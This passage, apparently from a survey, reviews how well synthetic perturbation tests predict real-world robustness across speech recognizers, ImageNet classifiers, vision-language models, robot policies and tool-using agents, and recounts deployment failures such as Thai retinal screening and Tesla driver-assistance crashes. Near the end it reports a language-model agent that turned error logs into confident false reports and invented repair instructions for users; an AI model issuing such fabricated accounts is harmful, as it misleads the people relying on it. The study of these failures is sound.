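| Distance | Qwen3-ASR | GPT-4o-transcribe | 0.36 |
| Obstruction | Qwen3-ASR | GPT-4o-transcribe | 0.16 |
| Echo | Qwen3-ASR | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.65 |
| Recording quality | Kimi-Audio | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 |
| Electronic distortion | Kimi-Audio | Qwen3-ASR | 0.29 |
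| Transmission dropouts | Qwen3-ASR | Qwen3-ASR | 0 |
| Mixed | Qwen3-ASR | Qwen3-ASR | 0 |

In six of the eight conditions, the system that does best on the simulated recordings is not the best on the real ones. Its word error rate on the real recordings is never more than 1.65 points above the lowest, though, because the leading systems are usually close together. The same system can score very differently on real and simulated recordings. With background noise, GPT-4o-transcribe has a word error rate of 13.2% on the real recordings and 45.8% on the simulated ones, while Kimi-Audio has 35.1% on the real recordings and 14.6% on the simulated ones. If these two had been the only candidates, choosing by simulation would have selected Kimi-Audio, whose error rate on the real recordings is 22 points higher.

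The real and simulated recordings aren't matched pairs. The 1,500 real ones come from the internet and from 16 participants, so the speakers, sentences and strength of the effects may differ from those in the 3,500 simulated ones. Xie and colleagues also tuned the simulator to real recordings by repeatedly retraining Qwen3-ASR on the simulator's output, which might make the simulated results a better guide for that system than for others. With that reservation, choosing Qwen3-ASR because it was best on the simulated mixtures would have given a result within 1.7 points of the best result on the real recordings in all eight conditions.

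## Correlations across hundreds of image classifiers

Most of these comparisons involved no more than a few dozen systems. Image classification allows a much larger one because researchers have published hundreds of trained ImageNet classifiers. Anyone can test these models on synthetic corruptions and on unaltered photographs that differ from ImageNet in some way, then check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. This takes little compute because nobody has to train a model. But the comparison is observational, and the models differ in architecture, training data and much else.

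Taori, Dave and colleagues collected 204 models for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They include 78 standard models, which trained on ImageNet with no special effort to make them robust, 86 models with such an effort (for example, data augmentation or training against worst-case perturbations) and 30 that trained on far more data. The 213 test conditions cover corruptions, worst-case perturbations and seven "natural" shifts, which use only unmodified images:

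- ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes
- single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
- the same two video collections, with a model counted as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar neighboring frames
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong

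### Effective robustness

As with the street-scene models, scores on synthetic and natural shifts can rise together because some models are better overall. Among the standard models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. An earlier video study by Gu and colleagues, which didn't adjust for clean accuracy, found a correlation near 0.95 between accuracy on color corruptions and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues adjusted for clean accuracy and found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5, but their videos also differed, since human reviewers had removed very blurry frames.

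To take clean accuracy into account, they fit a baseline to the standard models. For a model with clean accuracy $x$, the baseline predicts an accuracy on the shifted images of

$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from the fit. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy above this prediction:

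$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose model A classifies 80% of clean images and 75% of shifted images correctly, and model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. A made-up baseline with $w=1$ and $b=-0.7$ predicts a shifted accuracy of about 67% for A, because $\ln(0.8/0.2)-0.7\approx0.69$ is the log-odds of 67%, and about 82% for B. A's effective robustness is therefore +8 percentage points and B's is −6, although B makes slightly fewer mistakes on the shifted images.

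High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. A ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur has an effective robustness of +1.3 points on ImageNetV2, higher than almost all of the best models, but it classifies only 31.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on shifted images when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

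### Little transfer, except on video

The table gives the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic shifts and on natural ones, across the models that aren't standard.

| Natural shift | Average over corruptions | Average over worst-case perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
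| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts. That fits the results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but not those on the videos, where the correlations are moderate to strong.

Even the correlation of 0.84 is less useful than it looks. Models trained against worst-case perturbations have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighboring frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But this training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average, because it makes the model worse at classifying images in general.

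Some single corruptions predict natural shifts better than the average does. Brightness has a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2, and Gaussian noise only 0.08. These figures can depend on details as small as the file format, so it is risky to select corruptions by their correlation with natural shifts. For Gaussian blur and ObjectNet, the correlation is 0.40 when the blurred pictures come from ImageNet-C's saved JPEG files and −0.07 when a program blurs them during the test.

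A correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help. One model trained on pictures with altered color saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video, the specially trained model lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

Training on more data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's collection of 300 million images was slightly below the baseline.

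### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an early version of these findings. They argued that improvements on synthetic corruptions do carry over to the real world. Their most direct evidence is Real Blurry Images, the 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs, which cover 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs by searching for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry".

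Nine of the ten models tested are versions of ResNet-50. The table gives error rates in percent, and the middle column is the average over ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

| Model | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + pretraining on ten times as much data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + worst-case training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
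| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + artistic styles | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Every method that lowers the error on synthetic blur also lowers it on real blur, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. Clean accuracy can't explain this, because training with speckle noise, artistic styles, or DeepAugment combined with AugMix slightly raises the error on clean images but lowers it on real blur.

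The gains shrink on real photographs, however. DeepAugment and AugMix together remove 20 points of error on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. Some of the smaller differences may also be chance, since an error rate near 55% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. (Comparing two models on the same photographs is somewhat more precise than that.)

### Why the two studies disagree

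Both groups tested the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and both results hold for this model. Its average accuracy under corruptions is 58.3%, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it makes far fewer errors on real blur. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is practically zero (−0.1 points), and Taori and colleagues found no benefit on ObjectNet either. The groups therefore disagree mostly because they chose different natural shifts.

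Blur, like ImageNet-C's other corruptions, damages the image without changing its content. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet mostly change the content, such as which examples of an object appear and in what surroundings. There's little reason to expect robustness to damaged pixels to improve a model's performance on a sharp photograph of an unusual chair. The video results fit this explanation, since video frames are often a little blurry even after the worst ones are removed. Of all the corruptions, Gaussian blur has the highest correlation with single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, at 0.67.

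Hendrycks and colleagues' paper defends synthetic tests, but results on its other test sets are also good evidence that such tests have limits. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize kinds of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from Street View pictures of North American storefronts. A ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% on North American storefronts to 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing from new viewpoints and distances, no method helped much beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

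ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, is somewhere between the two kinds of shift. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues confirmed a large gain of 10.2 points in effective robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually changing images, cautions that ImageNet-R mixes changes of style with large changes in shape and perspective, so it's hard to tell which kind of change a method has helped with.

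The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions has a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Among models with robustness methods other than worst-case training, the correlation is 0.76. Pooling very different models can hide a relationship that holds within one group. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly compared versions of a single network, which removes many other differences but is less useful for choosing between unrelated models.

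Salt on the delivery robot's lens is more like blur than like a new set of objects, so the robot's makers have some reason to prefer a model that does well on corrupted images. They have much less reason to expect that model to do better than others in a French city when it was trained in a North American one.

### How uncertain the correlations are

Many of the 204 models are closely related, such as successive sizes of EfficientNet or the same ResNet-50 with slightly different training. If all 126 non-standard models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.25 on ImageNetV2 would be about 0.08 to 0.41. If they provide only as much information as 30 independent models, the interval widens to about −0.12 to 0.56. Under that same assumption, the correlation of 0.60 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is still clearly positive, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.79.

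Measuring effective robustness also requires a good baseline. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near zero and better ones improve steeply, because the images were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines instead of one. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) said their paper left unclear what users should do if a future dataset doesn't fit a single line either.

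### Models trained on web images

The baseline is less reliable when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on captioned pictures from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models appeared to have more effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when the clean test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared to have more when the clean test images came from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted images and makes its actual accuracy there look better than expected.

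Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

For models trained on 15 million images from LAION, adding a second clean test to the baseline reduced the average effective robustness on four natural shifts from 5.96 points to 0.00. On ImageNet-R, the baseline explained 22% of the variation between models with one clean test and 98% with two.

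This weakens the case that web data makes models robust in general, but it doesn't change the models' accuracy on ImageNet-R. If LAION contains many drawings, models that recognize drawings will score higher on a clean test from LAION, and adjusting for that test removes part of the advantage a buyer might want. The adjustment reduced the effective robustness of another group's LAION models on ImageNet-R from 39.8 points to 7.5, so some of the advantage remained. The method requires a clean test set for each model's training data, so it can't readily be used on models whose makers keep that data private.

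Studies from 2025 and 2026 add evidence, though none repeats the 2020 comparison at full scale. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and different web-scale training sets. Two of the models were closely related, and which of them did better depended on the perturbation. The one trained on more but less carefully selected data had little overall advantage. A correlation across web-trained models may therefore partly reflect what each training set happened to contain.

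Li and colleagues found that models that differ widely on LAION-C can score almost equally on ImageNet-C, which leaves little variation in the ImageNet-C scores for a correlation to detect. Averaging over corruption strengths can also hide differences between models. *CNS-Bench* tested seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that the ranking of models changed with the strength.

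Recent evidence is still mixed on whether synthetic and natural robustness go together. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP to the test images as they arrive. The researchers tested it on corruptions and also on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. It beat the best earlier method of this kind by 0.7 to 1.7 points on each of those last four datasets.

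In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), by contrast, the ranking of training methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where networks that had learned from a teacher network scored 70.7 to 71.2%, below the 72.2% of a network trained from scratch. That comparison includes only one run from scratch, and one of the other networks gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C just by finishing its training. Training time can easily differ that much between two published models, and adjusting for clean accuracy may not remove all of the effect of that difference.

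## Broad benchmarks of current vision-language, robot and tool-using models

The earlier studies tested image classifiers, which only had to name an object, and disturbed only the picture. Newer systems answer questions about pictures, move robot arms and call other software, so disturbances can enter in many more places. Researchers have built benchmarks that test these systems against many kinds of perturbation. Most of the models tested are fairly small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the performance drops may not be the same size in the best models.

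### Answering questions about pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* applies 42 of its 49 perturbation types at three severities. The other seven, such as flipping the picture, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in total. The main comparison tests nine models from four families on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 869 questions from MMBench mostly depend on what the picture shows, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro need more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

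On MMBench, between 64 and 90% of the low-severity perturbation types lowered a model's accuracy by at most 1 point. But low-severity glass blur reduced accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while high-severity darkening, which looks far worse to a person, reduced it by only 1.6. Resizing and warping the picture caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

Severity predicts difficulty poorly partly because the researchers ordered the levels by eye within each type of perturbation, so a "low" setting of one type isn't necessarily comparable with a "low" setting of another. The models may also be sensitive to different things than people are. Most of them cut a picture into small patches, and the researchers suggest, but didn't test, that glass blur and warping disrupt the patches, whereas darkening leaves the arrangement of the pixels intact. Even within glass blur, the lowest setting did the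 most harm on both sets of questions.

Turning the picture upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and a left-right flip lowered them by 6.9. Some of these losses may not reflect a weakness in the models, because a flip can change the correct answer to a question about what is on the left.

Losses were smaller on MMMU-Pro, mainly because the models needed the pictures less. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was slightly more accurate on average with perturbed MMMU-Pro pictures than with clean ones. A model can therefore appear robust to a perturbation because it hardly uses the perturbed input.

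### Robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They used 17 types of perturbation in four modalities: six in the camera image, five in the robot's movements, three in its surroundings and three in the instruction.

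They also tested BYOVLA, a method that finds distracting parts of an image and paints over them before the image reaches the model. It raised the success rate of a model called π0 by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 points with Gaussian noise. The average gain across visual corruptions was only 4.0 points, so most of it came from these two types. BYOVLA gave no gain in the other modalities.

Guo and colleagues conclude that visual robustness alone doesn't make a robot robust to other disturbances. That is probably right for BYOVLA, but its zero gain on those disturbances is partly a result of its design, because it changes only the picture and leaves the model as it was. Guo and colleagues' own method retrains the model on several kinds of perturbation, concentrating on the most harmful ones, and raised π0's success rate by 12.6 points across all 17 types.

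*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of seven models, which roboticists call policies. It uses 40 LIBERO tasks and 22 perturbation types: ten in vision, four in language, three in the robot's sense of its own position, three in its actions and two in its surroundings. With three severities and five random starts per task, each policy had 13,200 perturbed runs, plus 200 clean runs for comparison.

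| Policy | Clean success (%) | Perturbed success (%) | Share of success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking changes under perturbation. The change is small, though. CogACT moves from fifth place to third by passing two policies that had led it by one point, or two of the 200 clean runs. The comparison between GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA is more useful, because they had the same clean success rate but were 7.7 points apart under perturbation.

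The policies differ much more on single perturbation types. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its clean success rate, while the most robust policy kept 69%. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its clean success rate when instructions had typing errors, different wording or missing details, but only 0.4% when they had irrelevant extra clauses. A test suite with only the other three language types would have missed this failure.

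The two robot studies disagree about which modality is the most fragile. Guo and colleagues say it is action, because π0's success fell to 52.4% when the noise in its movements reached 2.5% of the allowed maximum, and to zero at 5%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the policies kept an average of 61% of their success when action was perturbed, compared with 55% for vision, 56% for language and 54% for the sense of position. The studies used different models and perturbed action differently. Guo and colleagues added five kinds of unwanted movement, while Chen and colleagues used noise, delayed commands and dropped commands. A ranking of modalities may therefore depend more on the few perturbations chosen for each one than on the modality itself.

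Part of the loss in Chen and colleagues' test may also have little to do with the perturbations. The policies kept at most 78% of their clean success on average under any type of perturbation, and TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success at every level of motion blur, including the mildest. If a loss doesn't grow with severity, something common to all the perturbed runs might be causing it. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would be a simple check.

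Occlusion, which hid 10 to 40% of the picture, was the hardest type of perturbation on average, cutting the policies' success rate to a third of their success rate without perturbations. This is the most worrying result for the delivery robot, because thick salt on the lens would also hide part of the picture.

### Tool-using agents and documented failures

A tool-using agent receives a request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and has to call the right tool with the right details. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 such tasks from five existing benchmarks and made 3,522 perturbed versions of them. Their 22 perturbation types fall into four groups:

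- wording: typing errors in the request, and rewordings of the request or of the tools' descriptions
- extra tools: duplicates with the same name as the right tool, or similar tools that do something else
- misleading descriptions: a near-copy of the right tool, with names and descriptions that make it easy to choose the wrong one
- run-time errors: an error message in response to the model's first call, after which the model gets another turn

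Zhou and colleagues tied every type of perturbation to a public bug report about agent software or to a published study. In one report, an agent copied a user's typing error into the name of a tool, and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software froze. They rechecked each report by hand and replaced two that turned out to describe something else. They acknowledge that four of the types have no exactly matching report, so these rest partly on research about how wording affects which tool an agent chooses.

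Choosing perturbation types from bug reports is better than guessing, but a bug report doesn't show how often a failure happens. The test can also differ from the failure that inspired it. The report behind the timeout test describes an agent that waited forever because its software had no time limit. In the test, the model receives a message that the time limit has passed, which is easier to recognize. The report about duplicate names concerns software that froze, while the test measures whether a model picks the right duplicate.

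### Which failures cost the most

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models. Twenty have at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other is o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 without publishing its size. The table gives the models' average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Group | Types | Average loss | Mildest type | Most harmful type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
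| Wording | 4 | 3 | 0.3 (reworded tool descriptions) | 8 (typing errors) |
| Extra tools | 6 | 15 | 9 (similar tools) | 19 (duplicate without a description) |
| Misleading descriptions | 6 | 41 | 25 (misleading cost, neutral name) | 57 (misleading cost, abbreviated name) |
| Run-time errors | 6 | 29 | 14 (unreadable response) | 49 (authorization error) |

Zhou and colleagues say that every model loses less than 5% on the first group. That is true of the average across the four types, but typing errors alone lower scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model. Averaging hides much of this loss because the three kinds of rewording lower scores very little.

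The 41-point loss for misleading descriptions overstates the problem. In two of the six types, the tester adds a tool with an abbreviated name and marks it as the only correct answer, although the original tool is still on the list. When asked for the capital of Brazil, for example, a model fails if it calls "country_info.capital" instead of the new "cou_info.cap". These changes alter the correct answer, so they aren't perturbations in the sense used here. Without these two types, the average loss is about 31 points, and o4-mini loses only 13.

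In the other four types, the user asks for a cheap or fast option, and the list contains a decoy whose description shows it is the worse choice. When the decoy's name suggested otherwise, for example by ending in "Budget", models lost about 36 points. With a neutral name they lost about 26, so the misleading name accounts for about 10 points. Part of the remaining 26 could come from a change in the tasks, because the clean score includes 51 tasks from a source that has no versions with extra tools or misleading descriptions.

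The run-time error tests have a different problem, because they credit a model only if it makes the correct call after the error message, even when that is not sensible. Trying again is reasonable after a timeout or an unreadable response, and models lost only about 15 points there. After a message that the password or key is invalid, the same call will normally fail again, and a careful agent would tell the user. Models lost 49 points on these errors and 43 on errors for making too many requests. Without these two types, the average loss is 21 points instead of 29.

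In Zhou and colleagues' detailed results, average losses vary more between types of run-time error (standard deviation about 15 points) than between models (about 10). LoopTool-8B, for example, lost 1.5 points after timeouts and 64.8 after authorization errors. The paper nevertheless describes the differences between error types as small compared with those between models.

The test is too easy in another respect, because the error disappears after the first call. When the timeout recurred up to three times, one model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

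### Training without run-time errors

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to perturbation types absent from training. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct tool calls. The training examples included 16 perturbation types from the first three groups but no run-time errors. They compared this model with a published one that other researchers had trained with the same recipe on clean examples.

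| Training of the same network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after run-time errors (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Half perturbed examples | 65.8 | 42.6 | 23.2 |
| All perturbed examples | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Perturbed training reduced the robustness gap by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Zhou and colleagues think the model learned to be more persistent. In 1,194 tests with run-time errors, failures from not calling any tool fell from 380 to about 240. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, but total failures still fell.

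Nearly all of the improvement from fully perturbed training could be general skill at calling tools. Compared with the starting model, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points on clean tasks and by 4.1 points after run-time errors. The starting model's gap was already 23.7 points, so training on clean examples had widened the gap, and training on perturbed examples mostly avoided this.

The half-perturbed set worked just as well as the set with more perturbed examples, whereas one might expect more of them to help more if they had taught the model to recover from errors. Each kind of training had only one run, and different researchers produced the clean-trained model, so chance differences between runs may have contributed to the gain. Some of the gain also came from repeating calls after authorization errors, where retrying has little value.

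A second experiment is better evidence of transfer. The researchers trained one model on wording changes and extra tools, and another on an equally large set that also included misleading descriptions. Accuracy on misleading descriptions was 18.8% for a model trained on clean data, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. Some robustness therefore carried over, with training on other types achieving a little over a third of the second model's gain. Image classifiers also benefited much more from training on the tested type itself.

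### Are perturbation types interchangeable?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task, and that different perturbations act as roughly the same kind of noise. If this is right, a tester needs little robustness testing and no wide suite of perturbations.

In one study, researchers gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions. The versions combined two wordings, two or four worked examples, two settings for the randomness of the model's output, and three kinds of formatting (unchanged, unusual characters instead of spaces, or random strings around the prompt). A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in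 the share of questions on which a model was robust. On film reviews, where the models had to say whether the writer liked the film, accuracy was 95 to 97% and the models were robust on 81 to 94% of the questions.

The link isn't just arithmetic. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 24 versions right only $0.97^{24}\approx 48\%$ of the time. Models can easily beat that figure because they tend to make their mistakes on the same hard questions. The accuracy in the main analysis is also an average over the same 24 versions, so it isn't a clean score that predicts how a model will handle something new.

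Even in this study, models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

The AgentRobustBench results can be used to test directly whether the disagreement comes from the kinds of perturbation, because the same models were tested on both simple rewordings and more serious failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no single setting, such as wording or formatting, explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in right and wrong answers. A similar calculation from Zhou and colleagues' averages agrees well with this, giving about 0.4% for the four wording types. It gives 7 to 8% for the six run-time errors on the same 199 tasks, and about 11% for all 22 types.

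These percentages look small because most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. Even the 0.4% includes the difference between typing errors, which lower scores by 8 points, and reworded tool descriptions, which barely lower them. Perturbation types can therefore differ enough to matter to a user even when they look interchangeable by this measure.

The link with competence also depends on the kind of perturbation. Across the 21 models, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy under wording changes, 0.88 with extra tools, 0.68 with misleading descriptions and 0.34 with run-time errors. The last figure is uncertain because there are only 21 models and many are related. Even if they were all independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, still far below the interval for wording changes (0.95 to 0.99). LoopTool-32B was more accurate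 than the smaller LoopTool-8B on the clean test (77.9% compared with 71.4%) but less accurate after run-time errors (38% compared with 42%).

The robot results support the same conclusion. Six of Chen and colleagues' seven policies succeeded in at least 92.5% of clean runs, but the success rate of each of those six fell by more than a third under perturbation.

Models that are more accurate on clean images also tend to do better on average across a wide suite of image perturbations. On both question sets in *VLM-RobustBench*, the models' ranking by clean accuracy correlates at about 0.85 with their ranking by mean corruption error. This is partly because corruption error includes mistakes that a model would also make on clean images.

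Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to tool use, so the studies conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' advice to spend less effort measuring robustness seems reasonable for rewordings and formatting changes on tasks that a model almost always gets right. A tester with a limited budget should cut back on those tests before tests of failing tools, delayed commands or blocked cameras.

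## Failures recorded in deployment

People who build a benchmark choose its disturbances in advance, even when they start from bug reports, as Zhou and colleagues did. Records of systems in use can also contain disturbances that nobody thought to include.

### Eye photographs that were too poor to grade

Diabetes can damage the retina, and nurses in Thailand photograph patients' eyes to look for this damage. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied how a Google system that grades these photographs worked in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited the clinics over eight months to watch the nurses work and interview them.

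Lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The system's designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. In the clinics that Beede and colleagues visited, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

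An earlier accuracy test on Thai patients had used 25,326 photographs, all of them good enough to grade, so it could not have revealed this problem. ImageNet-C would have covered part of it, because it includes several kinds of blur, but its brightness corruption doesn't darken pictures. Its score also counts only right and wrong answers, while the problem in the clinics was that the system often gave no answer.

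High accuracy can hide this kind of failure. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred to a specialist, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable pictures and poor eyesight, so we can't tell how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

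The researchers responded by having eye specialists review the ungradable pictures alongside the patients' medical records, instead of referring all those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

American clinics have had similar trouble. In a 2024 study at Temple University, reported by The Hospitalist, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

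### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA reported that the car killed a pedestrian in one of them. The agency learned of the crashes from mandatory crash reports.

By March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had counted nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that the cameras could no longer see well or warned the driver only just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes, and in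 each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

ImageNet-C contains synthetic fog, but no glare or dust. Tesla hasn't published its own tests, which may have covered all three. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after 2021, when the company began to drop radar. The agency also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla may therefore have known about the weakness before the crashes, in which case the failure would not have been one of testing.

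The Thai system rejected too many pictures, and Tesla's system kept operating when its cameras had very poor visibility. A test that records only whether the model's answer is right would miss both problems. The delivery robot's makers should also check whether the robot stops when salt covers its lens, and how often it stops when it could safely continue.

The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is also examining six more incidents that may be related. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the current stage, an engineering analysis, as the last investigative step. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. The investigation seems to have still been open in early December, with no recall.

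### An agent that turned error logs into news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents from eight weeks of continuously running one language-model agent. In four of them, error logs, outdated alerts or inserted summaries got into the model's input, and the model turned them into confident false reports. Users read about software releases and platform crises that didn't exist, and received invented instructions for repairing the operating system.

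None of these failures caused a crash, so the usual alarms might not have gone off. The researchers found the causes by reconstructing the whole chain of events behind each incident. The failures that stayed hidden longest arose at the boundary between two parts of the system, such as the stored code and its deployed copy.

AgentRobustBench also contains error messages, but only as replies to tool calls, where they would normally appear. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a study of 900 simulated runs, had tested something closer to this disturbance and found that distracting data led models into faulty reasoning. A tester who knew that study could have foreseen the general problem, though probably not the invented repair instructions.

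Even routine maintenance can be a disturbance. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether restarting, replacing or shutting down the software around a correctly working agent breaks it.

### Why failure counts are hard to interpret

A failure log shows which failures people noticed, and that depends on three things. In the earlier notation, $w_k$ is the share of inputs with disturbance type $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's error rate on them. Let $q_k$ be the chance that somebody records such a failure. The expected share of the log that type $k$ takes up is then

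$$\frac{w_k r_k q_k}{\sum_j w_j r_j q_j}.$$

Glare could account for many of the failures in a log because it is common, because the system handles it badly, or because people usually report the crashes it causes. The log alone can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose a car crashes five times in 1 million miles of driving in glare and twice in 100,000 miles of driving in dust. More of the crashes happen in glare, but the crash rate is four times as high in dust (20 per million miles compared with 5). To calculate these rates, we need the *denominator*, here the number of miles driven in each condition.

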